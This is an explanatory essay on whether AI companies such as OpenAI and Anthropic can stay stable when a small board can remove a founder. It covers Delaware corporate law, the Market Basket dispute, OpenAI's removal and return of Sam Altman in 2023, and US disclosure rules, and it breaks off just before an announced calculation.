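# Can AI companies be stable when a small board can remove a founder without a public explanation?

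## Who controls an AI company, and what stability means

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are American companies and two of the largest AI developers. Co-founders still run both, but each has a board of directors with the legal power to dismiss its chief executive. Boards seldom use that power on a successful founder. OpenAI's did in November 2023, when four directors dismissed Sam Altman, the co-founder and chief executive, and gave the public almost no reason. He returned within five days. Both companies have since grown many times over. The stability of such a company depends on who holds power inside it, which company law only partly determines.

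### Directors, officers, shareholders and founders

OpenAI and Anthropic, like many large American firms, are Delaware corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do. Shareholders elect the directors, who normally choose the officers. The officers, led by the chief executive, run the company from day to day on authority from the board. Shareholders ordinarily cannot dismiss a chief executive themselves, but the holders of a majority of the votes can usually replace the directors without cause and hope that the new board acts. These rules give founders no special powers. A founder's power comes from holding an office, a board seat or a block of votes, or from the loyalty of people whom the company would struggle to replace.

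A few directors can be enough to remove a chief executive. Unless the charter (the company's founding document) or the bylaws (its internal rules) require more, a majority of the seats makes a quorum and a majority of the directors present decides. On a board of six, four directors can therefore hold a valid meeting, and three of them can dismiss the chief executive. Directors can also act without meeting by signing a written consent, but ordinarily every director must sign, so a chief executive with a board seat can block this route by refusing. A nonprofit's charter may set different rules.

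A board can normally dismiss a chief executive "without cause", meaning that it need not prove misconduct or bad results. A recent dispute at Market Basket, a New England grocery chain with almost $8 billion in annual revenue and over 30,000 employees, tested the limits of this power. Arthur Demoulas had run the company profitably for nearly two decades. His three sisters together held about 61 per cent of the shares, and he held 28 per cent. Between 2019 and 2023 the sisters used their votes to put three outside directors on the five-member board, and in 2025 those three suspended and then dismissed him. He challenged the dismissal in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, and the judge ruled for the directors (Laster, 2026, *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*).

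The bylaws allowed dismissal without cause, so the dispute was about whether the directors had acted in good faith. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors informed themselves and honestly believed they were serving the company, and ask only whether the decision was rational. Laster quoted an earlier description of the rule as "something as close to non-review as our law contemplates". To overcome the presumption, Demoulas had to prove that at least two of the three directors were conflicted, careless or acting in bad faith. He proved that he was a good operator, but that didn't help him, because directors may also weigh a chief executive's resistance to oversight and his relations with the owners. Judges and scholars often describe hiring, monitoring and firing the chief executive as a board's most important task, and a board could hardly perform it without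 this deference, because it would have to win a trial on the merits each time.

A board also does not have to warn a founder before voting to remove them at a regular meeting. *Baker Botts Prevails in Critical Delaware Supreme Court Case* (Posgate, 2014) reports the ruling that established this, which held that the directors of Allegro, a Dallas company, had lawfully removed its founder, Eldon Klaassen, without telling him beforehand that the vote was coming. Klaassen was also the controlling shareholder, as the law-journal article *Klaassen v. Allegro Dev. Corp* points out, but his majority of the votes did not protect him at that meeting. However, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb read the ruling as strongly implying that directors must have notice of the agenda before a special meeting, one held outside the regular calendar. And according to *There's Only One Boss* (2026), the law firm Goodwin's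 summary of the Market Basket case, directors may keep their plans to themselves but may not actively deceive the person they mean to remove.

### Whom the board serves

The directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider employees, customers or the public only if doing so advances the shareholders' financial interests, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duty to the organisation and its stated purpose, and a state attorney general polices the use of its charitable assets. A nonprofit board may therefore turn down money or shut a profitable activity if the purpose requires it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, promising research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's direction, capped investors' returns at 100 times their stake, and bound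 the subsidiary to the nonprofit's mission, according to *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025). Investors could put billions into the subsidiary without getting a vote on the board that governed it.

The public benefit corporation sits between the two forms. Delaware created it in 2013, and both OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic now use it. It is a for-profit company whose directors, under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. This duty is hard to enforce because only shareholders can sue over it, and they need 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The threshold is $2 million for Anthropic, whose shares now trade publicly. For OpenAI,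 still private, 2 per cent would have cost roughly $17 billion at the price investors paid in February 2026. The company must report on its public benefit every two years, but only to shareholders unless its own rules go further. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, describes the first Delaware ruling on these directors' duties, in July 2026, which dismissed the shareholders' claims. An informed and disinterested director meets the duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" the decision. The form therefore allows directors to put a mission ahead of profit but does very little to compel them to.

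Duties matter less if the founder picks the directors. Dual-class shares make that possible by giving some shares, usually the founders', more votes than others. If a founder owns 15 per cent of a company in shares with ten votes each, and everyone else holds one-vote shares, the founder has about 64 per cent of the votes and can elect the whole board. The board can still legally dismiss the founder, but directors know before they vote that the founder can usually replace them afterwards. A charter can also let one class of shares elect particular directors, in which case only that class can remove them without cause, or it can give one director more votes than another. Anthropic uses share classes to let a trust with no financial stake elect most of its board.

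### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) made a distinction that the law does not, between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A restaurant owner, for example, has the right to set the menu. But if only the chef knows what the kitchen cooks well and what fish will cost on Friday, the owner will approve almost any menu the chef proposes, so the chef has the real authority.

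In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which projects are worth doing. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. An informed superior picks her own favourite. An uninformed one approves what an informed subordinate recommends, because choosing blind could turn out worse. The subordinate's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − E) × e. If a part-time board is informed about one decision in five and a chief executive about nine in ten (the numbers are invented), the chief executive gets his way 72 per cent of the time, with no legal right to it. This holds only while the two want broadly similar things. Where their aims diverge sharply, Aghion and Tirole find that the subordinate may tell the superior less, for fear of what she will do once she knows. Market Basket's directors also came to receive less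 information. They received an annual budget from 2019 to 2021 because the company's loan documents required one, and Demoulas stopped supplying it when the company had repaid the loan.

But even a board that knows everything it needs to know lacks real authority if nobody carries out its decisions. In the basic model the subordinate never has a reason to quit, so the model is little help in explaining what happens when people refuse an order. Herbert Simon, whose 1951 definition of authority Aghion and Tirole quote in a footnote, started with the worker's consent. He held that a boss has authority over a worker only so far as the worker permits the boss to choose, within an "area of acceptance".

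An earlier Market Basket board fired Demoulas in 2014. Employees walked out for weeks, customers boycotted the shops, many suppliers stopped filling orders, and eventually every store closed. The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and nearly went bankrupt. Within about two months, the relatives who had backed the firing agreed to sell their shares for $1.6 billion, and Demoulas returned. Laster did not accept Demoulas's claim that he had nothing to do with the walkout.

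### Four kinds of stability

A company can be stable in four senses: it keeps operating and serving its customers, its financing holds, its stated mission holds, and its governing body's decisions stand. At Market Basket, the board's decision collapsed in 2014, and the business recovered afterward. The board's 2025 decision stood, and on Laster's account the company has performed well since under an interim chief executive. Business performance and whether the board's decisions stand are most of what a grocery chain has to worry about. An AI company with a public mission has a harder problem, because measures that protect its financing can weaken the mission.

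Suppose investors have backed a company because they trust its founder, but the directors come to believe that the founder is steering it away from its purpose. Keeping the founder would preserve the financing but damage the mission. Dismissing the founder might rescue the mission, or might lose everything if the staff and the money move to a rival with no such mission. A board can also make sure its decisions stand by never making one that the founder opposes, and it would then look stable from outside.

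Investment terms can reflect the tension between money and mission. OpenAI's funding round of October 2024 valued it at $157 billion, and Feldman and colleagues, citing the *New York Times*, report that the investment would turn into debt if OpenAI did not restructure as a for-profit business within two years. They see in OpenAI's history an apparent incompatibility between its original aims and profit. That may be too strong, since the restructuring of October 2025 left the nonprofit with the power to appoint and remove the for-profit company's directors, but investors plainly had a say in the company's structure. A company's mission can also affect how investors value it. In June 2026 Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* raised the possibility that some investors would mark down Anthropic's shares because of its public benefit status. If they did, this did not prevent Anthropic's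 share offering five months later from being the largest on record.

### How much now depends on these boards

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in late 2023, the company was worth about $86 billion. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reports that in February 2026 investors committed $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, and that more than 9 million paying business users relied on ChatGPT for work. Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 raised $81 billion, nearly OpenAI's entire value three years earlier, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Landymore, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, 2026).

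Despite its size, OpenAI still depends on outside investors to cover its losses. Landymore, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, puts its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a year) at $50 billion at the end of November 2026, the same as two months before and 20 per cent below what the company had hoped for. It made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter and was having trouble closing a $20 billion funding round. A sudden change of leadership gives investors in such a company a reason to wait.

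### Three conditions

The worry about a small board removing a founder involves three conditions: few people decide, they give the public no reasons, and the company depends on people who can leave or withhold money. One condition can exist without the others. Company law normally lets a few people make such decisions, and this causes most firms no trouble. At Market Basket in 2025, only three people decided, but they had given Demoulas a written list of their concerns months before they suspended him, and they later defended their reasons at a public trial.

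A board's silence does more harm when the company needs the cooperation of employees, customers and lenders, who must decide whether to go along with a dismissal that nobody has explained. How much harm it does depends on their alternatives. Market Basket's employees walked out because they wanted their old boss back, but if he had stayed away, most of them would have had to return to the shops or look for other work. An AI researcher may already have an offer from a competitor, and an investor who doubts the new management can withhold the next payment.

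## How OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023

The board that dismissed Altman belonged to OpenAI, Inc., a nonprofit with no shareholders who could vote its directors out. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes the chain of companies beneath it. The nonprofit wholly owned a management company, OpenAI GP LLC, through which it controlled the for-profit side. The business itself was OpenAI Global, LLC, whose investors had accepted a cap on their returns. A holding company, in which the nonprofit, employees and investors had stakes, owned most of OpenAI Global, and Microsoft had a minority interest.

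Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI without getting a seat on the board. The BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* attributes this to the board's purpose, since directors guided by a mission did not need to give investors a say. When OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019, it announced that the company's first duty was to the OpenAI Charter, a published statement of principles. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this duty came before their own returns, even if they lost their whole stake.

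### Four votes out of six

The bylaws also gave the directors great freedom to remove one another. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, includes a copy. The directors are also the nonprofit's only "members", roughly the equivalent of shareholders in an ordinary company. Only members can elect directors, remove them or amend the bylaws. They can remove a director at any time, with or without cause. They can do this without a meeting, and without anyone having to tell the director concerned, if as many members sign a written consent as would have to vote for the removal with every member present.

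A written consent of the board would ordinarily have needed Altman's own signature. When the directors acted as members, a majority was enough.

Acting at a board meeting would probably have taken only three votes, but it would have warned Altman. Any two directors could call a meeting by phone or email, but they had to give 48 hours' notice to every director, including Altman and his ally Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and board chair. To act without notice, four of the six directors had to sign. Those four could remove both men from the board and then, as the only remaining directors, agree unanimously to dismiss Altman as chief executive. The bylaws allowed this route, but accounts of the day describe video calls and give little detail about paperwork.

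The filed version of these bylaws allows no more than seven directors, but the board began 2023 with nine, so OpenAI must have amended them by then. Three directors then left: Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist; Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist with ties to Elon Musk; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Their seats were still empty in November. Three of the remaining six directors worked for the company: Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank.

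The four directors who turned against Altman would have been one vote short of a majority on a board of nine. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it had not been feasible. He had been waiting for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and the run of departures gave him that chance. Even then, all four votes were necessary, so the plan would have failed if Sutskever or any of the outsiders had changed their mind beforehand.

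### Five days in November

Altman learned of his dismissal around noon Pacific time on Friday 17 November, minutes before it took effect, on a video call he joined from the Las Vegas Grand Prix. Within half an hour, Sutskever told Brockman on another call. Brockman chaired the board but had not known it was meeting, which Fortune (2023) described as odd because a chair usually decides when and where a board meets. The directors removed Brockman from the board but wanted him to stay as president. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him. Microsoft had almost no warning, and its share price fell. The public statement gave one reason for Altman's dismissal, a lack of candour with the board, but no examples.

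The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Sutskever defended the decision at a staff meeting and denied that it was a hostile takeover. Altman gathered advisers, former employees and lawyers at his house to plan his return. By Saturday the directors were discussing his return with him. According to press reports, they agreed in principle to resign and take him back, but then missed a deadline.

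Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) covers Sutskever's testimony that the remaining directors met Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would run OpenAI. In his deposition, Sutskever recalled a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, siblings who had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, but did not know which side had made the approach. He said that Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks ended very quickly. Press reports in 2023 said that Dario Amodei had simply declined. Sutskever opposed the merger and recalled that the other directors were much more favourable, especially Toner.

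On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to the office to negotiate, with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, mediating. Altman's side wanted a new board and a statement clearing him of wrongdoing. Murati now intended to rehire both men, and she and two other senior executives pressed the directors to resign. The directors instead replaced her as chief executive. Two technology executives reportedly turned the job down before Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch, accepted it and became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

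By Monday nearly all the staff, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported that morning, in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, that Sutskever had announced he "deeply regrets" his part in the removal and had threatened to quit unless the board resigned. He later testified that he had stayed off the internet for most of the weekend and had not known at first that Microsoft planned to hire Altman and his colleagues.

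D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held a majority on the four-member board after Sutskever changed sides. Only sitting directors could elect new ones, so anyone who wanted Altman back had to persuade the directors to vote themselves out.

Overnight from 21 to 22 November, the board agreed to bring Altman back as chief executive. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair of a new board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to stay. Brockman also got his job back, but both men returned without their board seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale had finished the investigation.

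### The directors' case

In November 2023, outsiders had to guess why the board had dismissed Altman. One report tied the dismissal to Q*, a research project on mathematical reasoning. Many people assumed the cause was a dispute over safety, but Shear said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The directors' account came out over the next two and a half years.

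Toner gave the first long account of the removal in May 2024. She said that Altman had not told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT, had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said that two executives had told the board of "psychological abuse" and supplied screenshots as evidence of lying and manipulation, and that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman.

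The directors' reasons became evidence in a lawsuit that went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its nonprofit purpose and wanted both removed from their posts. Toner testified by video that the directors had acted because of "a pattern of behavior" rather than any single cause, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. She also repeated under oath that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and said she was used to the board not being informed (*OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, Daily Journal, 2026).

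The ChatGPT example matters even though ChatGPT was only a research preview when it came out and few people inside OpenAI expected much of it. A part-time board depends on the chief executive for most of what it knows. It can accept decisions it dislikes, but it can't judge his decisions if it can't rely on what he tells it, and this board had the job of deciding whether a commercial company was keeping to a charitable purpose. If Toner's account is right, the directors had lost much of their real authority well before they tried to use their formal power to remove Altman.

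Other witnesses supported her. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a former director who had voted for the removal blamed Altman's deceptions for that culture. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her. Her testimony carries weight because she had wanted him back. When he texted her during the crisis to ask whether things were going well or badly, she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

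Sutskever supplied the most detailed accusations. In the autumn of 2023 he took his concerns to Toner and then to the other outside directors. When they asked for supporting screenshots, he sent them a 52-page memo. He wrote on its first page that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying", undermines his executives and sets them against each other. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman. In court he confirmed the charge against Altman, and Reuters reports his view that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the safe creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people in every area. Sutskever's OpenAI shares were then worth about $7 billion, so he had little to gain financially from damaging the company's chief executive.

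In April 2026, *The New Yorker* described a dossier of about 70 pages that Sutskever and others had compiled at the board's request. The page count may be higher because the dossier includes the Brockman memo or is a different version. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) notes that the magazine's reporters, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, also drew on memos Dario Amodei wrote while at OpenAI. Amodei now runs OpenAI's main competitor, but he made his complaints before he founded it. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Farrow said he and Marantz had interviewed more than 100 people and obtained over 200 pages of documents connected with a close colleague of Altman's.

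### Altman's answer, and what remains in dispute

At the trial, Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person" and said he had not been aware of some of the specific accusations, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also criticised the board's handling of his removal. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as blaming "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" and saying he was "not trying to deceive the board". He therefore accepted that the directors no longer trusted him but disputed that he had given them good reason.

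Sutskever's memo is weaker evidence than its length suggests. He said in his deposition that most of the screenshots, perhaps all, had come from Murati. In one section, he accused Altman of lying to her about what Jason Kwon, a senior executive, thought of the safety review for a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had not asked Kwon about this, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. He also wrote that Altman had lost an earlier job at the start-up investor Y Combinator for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he had not checked it with Lightcap. When a lawyer asked why he had not spoken to various people named in the memo, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

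Some of the examples also fall short of lying. In one, Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Dario Amodei's demands to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. That is indecision, or perhaps a wish to please everyone. In another, Altman had told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, then the director of research, conflicting things about how the company would be run. A manager can do this by lying, being vague or changing his mind, and screenshots will not always show which.

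Sutskever said that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", though he had learned no facts that changed his view. Murati testified under oath about her own dealings with Altman, so that part of the case against him no longer rests on hearsay. The case still relies on hearsay for several incidents that involved other people.

It is well documented that the outside directors had the memo before they voted, and that several people who worked closely with Altman have sworn that he misled them or others. Whether he meant to is disputed, as are many of the individual incidents. The trial did not settle these disputes, because Musk's claims were about OpenAI's founding purpose, and Altman's candour with his directors in 2023 was only evidence in the case. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's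 *Live updates*.

In October 2023, Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He and Altman discussed whether she should leave the board, and at one point Sutskever supported it. A sceptic could therefore see the vote to remove Altman as a fight over who would keep a seat. The law firm Foley & Lardner saw no apparent conflict of interest in the dismissal, unless the directors had acted mainly to entrench themselves as a bloc of "effective altruists" (members of a movement that worries a great deal about AI risk). The directors were willing to discuss handing the company to someone else that weekend, which is evidence against entrenchment.

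### What secrecy cost the directors

The directors had serious reasons for removing Altman, and Delaware law did not require proof, but they carried out the decision badly. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had spent about a year gathering evidence, so only the final stage was rushed.

Much of the trouble came from the directors' secrecy, though they had a sensible reason for it. Sutskever sent his memo only to the three outside directors, using a form of disappearing email. He believed that Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he learned of them. The plan needed all four votes, so Altman could block it by winning over one director, and surprise was probably the only way to get the decision made.

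But the same secrecy kept the directors from testing their evidence. Sutskever had suggested in the memo that they talk to particular colleagues, but he never discussed with the directors whether they did. Interviews would have exposed weak points in the evidence, and might have produced witnesses willing to defend the decision in front of the staff. On Friday afternoon, the only document the directors had ready was written for three readers and full of private messages and unchecked stories, so they could hardly publish it.

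The directors also had no settled successor. Murati looked like a safe choice because she had provided much of the evidence and, by Sutskever's account, had talked with him about removing Altman "for a long time". But within two days she was working to bring Altman back. The directors seem to have assumed that anyone who shared their complaints would also support removing him, but a person could think Altman deceptive and still prefer him to the collapse of the company. After Murati, the directors looked for a chief executive in public, in the middle of a crisis, and the staff could see that they had no plan.

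The four directors who removed Altman did not consult Microsoft, although OpenAI ran on its computers. Sutskever, the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI, misjudged his colleagues, whom he had not expected "to feel strongly either way" about the removal.

The directors had a fair excuse for keeping Microsoft out until the last moment, because any outsider they consulted might have warned Altman, and Microsoft had billions at stake and a good relationship with him. But the four could have written a statement of reasons that they were willing to publish, and found out whether Murati would stay in the job under pressure, without consulting outsiders. They could also have suspended Altman and investigated before deciding, much as Market Basket's directors suspended Arthur Demoulas before they dismissed him. Instead, Shear promised an investigation after the dismissal.

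### Whether the company's destruction could fit its mission

At a meeting during the crisis, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to press reports, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever confirmed the gist of her reply in his deposition and thought that she had put it "even more directly than that".

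There is a serious argument behind the remark, even if it sounds reckless from a company director. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, stated the premise in *An Open Letter*, which says that OpenAI is trying to build AGI but that its mission is to ensure AGI benefits all of humanity. A company can be a means to that end and can stop being a good one. If the directors honestly believed that the chief executive could not be trusted with a dangerous technology and that nobody could supervise him, keeping the company going under him might do more harm than losing it. OpenAI's Charter also supports this argument. It promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-minded rival that is close to building AGI and help it instead, a commitment that Not For Private Gain lists among OpenAI's safeguards as "stop-and-assist". Investors and staff had signed papers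 accepting that the mission might cost them their stakes.

OpenAI's original legal documents partly support Toner's argument. The 2015 certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI included in its California filing, provides for the nonprofit to be wound up and its remaining assets to go to another charity or to the government, so the founders had allowed for it to end. But the certificate also states that the nonprofit's specific purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, which is a reason to keep its laboratory open. The wording about AGI benefiting humanity, which the campaigners quote from the articles, fits Toner's argument much better.

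The best argument against letting OpenAI collapse is that its employees could have continued the work elsewhere. Most of them were ready to work under Altman at Microsoft, which had no charitable mission and no nonprofit board above it. The directors would have lost control over the work, and it would have continued under a man they distrusted. The collapse would have served OpenAI's mission only if what followed was better than OpenAI under Altman. A merger with Anthropic might have met that condition, at least for someone who trusted Anthropic more, but only if the staff had gone along with it. Once the merger talks failed and the staff were preparing to leave for Microsoft, it was hard to name an outcome that would have met the condition.

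Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would fit its mission, but that in November 2023 it "definitely" would not have. According to CTech, an Israeli technology news site, he testified that he had backed Altman's return because he felt the company would otherwise be destroyed.

Toner was probably right about what the mission permitted and wrong if she meant that it favoured collapse that weekend. Her position still has one advantage over the reply, because anyone who can credibly threaten to wreck a company can overrule directors who will never let it fail, whatever the bylaws say. A board that means to put a mission first has to be willing to lose the company in some circumstances, and the people it deals with have to believe that it is. OpenAI's directors may have been willing, but the company's collapse threatened the staff much less than it threatened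 the board, because the staff had somewhere else to go.

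## What a board must explain, and what silence does

OpenAI's staff, investors and suppliers had to decide whether to accept Altman's dismissal based on one sentence about his candour. The directors broke no disclosure rule by saying no more. American law requires boards to say very little about why a chief executive has left, even at publicly traded companies.

### The disclosure rules

A private company doesn't have to explain a founder's removal to the public. Securities law requires continuing public reports mainly from companies with listed shares, and OpenAI had no listed shares. As a nonprofit, it filed an annual tax return, which lists officers and their pay but not why anyone left. Investors in a private company can negotiate for more information, but they usually have to keep it confidential.

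When a chief executive retires, resigns or is dismissed, a listed US company must report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, within four business days. The company files Form 8-K, which is for events too important to wait for the next quarterly report. Under Item 5.02(b) of the form, it must disclose the departure and its date, but not the reason. A board that has told its chief executive to resign or be fired can truthfully report a resignation.

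The company must also describe any significant severance deal, so shareholders may learn what a departing chief executive will receive before they learn why he left. WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024) lists the appointment of certain new officers, which can include a successor, among the events that a company may report later than usual in limited circumstances.

The rule is much stricter for a director who resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices. If an executive officer knows the reason, the company must describe the disagreement and file any letter the director wrote about it. It must also show the director its account and publish any reply. Companies therefore often state that there was no disagreement. When the Stanford professor Persis Drell left Nvidia's board in January 2026, the chipmaker cited a "new professional challenge"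 and no disagreements in its filing, according to TechCentral.ie's *Stanford professor Persis Drell steps down from Nvidia’s board of directors* (2026).

If OpenAI had been a publicly listed company, it would have had to report Altman's dismissal within days, but it could have said even less about the cause than it did. The directors who left when he returned might have had more chance to be heard, because OpenAI would have had to publish their resignation letters if they had resigned over a disagreement about how he ran the company.

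A listed company's statements must also not mislead investors. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that under the main anti-fraud rule's ban on misleading statements, investors can sue over a half-truth, meaning a statement that misleads because of what it omits, but not over pure silence. A cautious lawyer will therefore prefer a two-line announcement to a partial explanation.

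The reasons for a departure can still matter legally because they affect pay. McDonald's dismissed its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, in 2019 over a relationship with an employee. It treated the dismissal as "without cause", which let him keep share awards worth tens of millions of dollars. In 2023 the SEC found that McDonald's should have told shareholders that the board had chosen to treat the dismissal this way.

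### One sentence and a memo

OpenAI's directors announced on 17 November 2023 that Altman was leaving after "a deliberative review process". They had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for them to do their job, and they no longer had confidence in him. 9to5Mac's *Sam Altman officially rejoins the OpenAI board after internal review* (2024) called these "the vaguest of reasons".

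Boards usually thank a successful chief executive when he leaves and wish him well. OpenAI's directors in effect accused Altman of misleading them, but were vague about what he had done. The accusation could have meant anything from concealed fraud to a few unanswered emails, and the directors gave nobody the means to check it.

The next day Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote to the staff after talking to the board. He said the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with OpenAI's finances, business, safety, security or privacy practices, and called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". His message would have reassured anyone who feared a hidden crime or a dangerous new model. But it also ruled out most of the reasons that could have justified removing a chief executive overnight, and the reason it gave is one that people normally deal with by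 talking.

The memo was probably accurate, but only in a narrow sense. Toner later complained that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about safety processes, which is a charge about his honesty and could be true even if the processes themselves were sound. An employee who had seen none of the evidence could hardly have drawn that distinction from the memo. According to press reports at the time, even Emmett Shear, whom the directors had chosen to run the company, told people he would not stay unless the board could document its reasons to him.

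### Why a board might stay silent

Directors who publish an accusation risk a defamation lawsuit, which in American law requires a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. A public figure such as Altman would also have to prove that the directors knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. That standard protects directors well if they have checked their facts. Much of Sutskever's memo was unchecked, so each specific example the directors published would have added risk. Saying that they had lost confidence in Altman was much safer because nobody could prove it false. But the statement was safe because it left out specific facts, so it told the staff almost nothing.

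Silence can also protect witnesses. If the board had given details of the screenshots Murati supplied, colleagues could have identified her from them. A board that exposes people who bring it complaints will receive fewer complaints.

Lawyers have their own reasons to recommend saying little. Any public account can become evidence in a later case, and directors who reveal what their lawyers told them may lose the right to keep that advice confidential. Severance talks also encourage silence, because a departing executive may accept less money, or go quietly, in return for an agreed statement and a mutual promise not to criticise each other. This last reason hardly applies to OpenAI, where the directors were discussing Altman's return within a day of removing him.

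These are good arguments against publishing the evidence, but weaker ones against showing it to a few people in confidence. In most American states, defamation law gives speakers some protection when they tell people who share a legitimate interest in the subject, such as a company's senior managers. Speakers lose that protection if they act maliciously or tell people who have no need to know. OpenAI's directors could have shown selected evidence to a few executives, or asked a retired judge to read the whole file.

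### The WilmerHale review

An outside examination came only after Altman had returned. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, and two of its new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw the work. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of the findings but no report.

According to the summary, the old board acted within its "broad discretion" when it dismissed Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal". The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust and, like Lightcap, ruled out concerns about product safety, finances and statements to investors as causes. They also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. This is hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" that the directors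 had announced. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) reported the lawyers' further finding that the directors had not realised the dismissal would "destabilize" the company.

The finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" does not clear him, though many readers thought it did. A board can dismiss a chief executive without cause, so very little conduct obliges it to do so. The finding is consistent with Altman having repeatedly misled directors who could reasonably have either kept or fired him, and also with the directors having overreacted to ordinary friction. The summary leaves open the more useful question of whether his conduct gave a reasonable board good grounds to stop trusting him.

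The lawyers had access to the evidence and, unlike the staff, could question people. But they were working for a board that had taken office as part of the deal to bring Altman back, and the company he ran published the result in an announcement that also expressed full confidence in him and Brockman. Without a report, outsiders cannot tell which accusations the lawyers tested or whose account they believed. 9to5Mac concluded that the cause of the removal was still a mystery. The review provided some accountability inside the boardroom by giving the new directors reasons they could examine and act on, but employees who had signed the letter and customers who relied on the company received only a few paragraphs.

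### How much silence should count against a board

People who hear no explanation will draw conclusions from the silence. A small calculation, using only invented numbers, illustrates how much they might reasonably infer.

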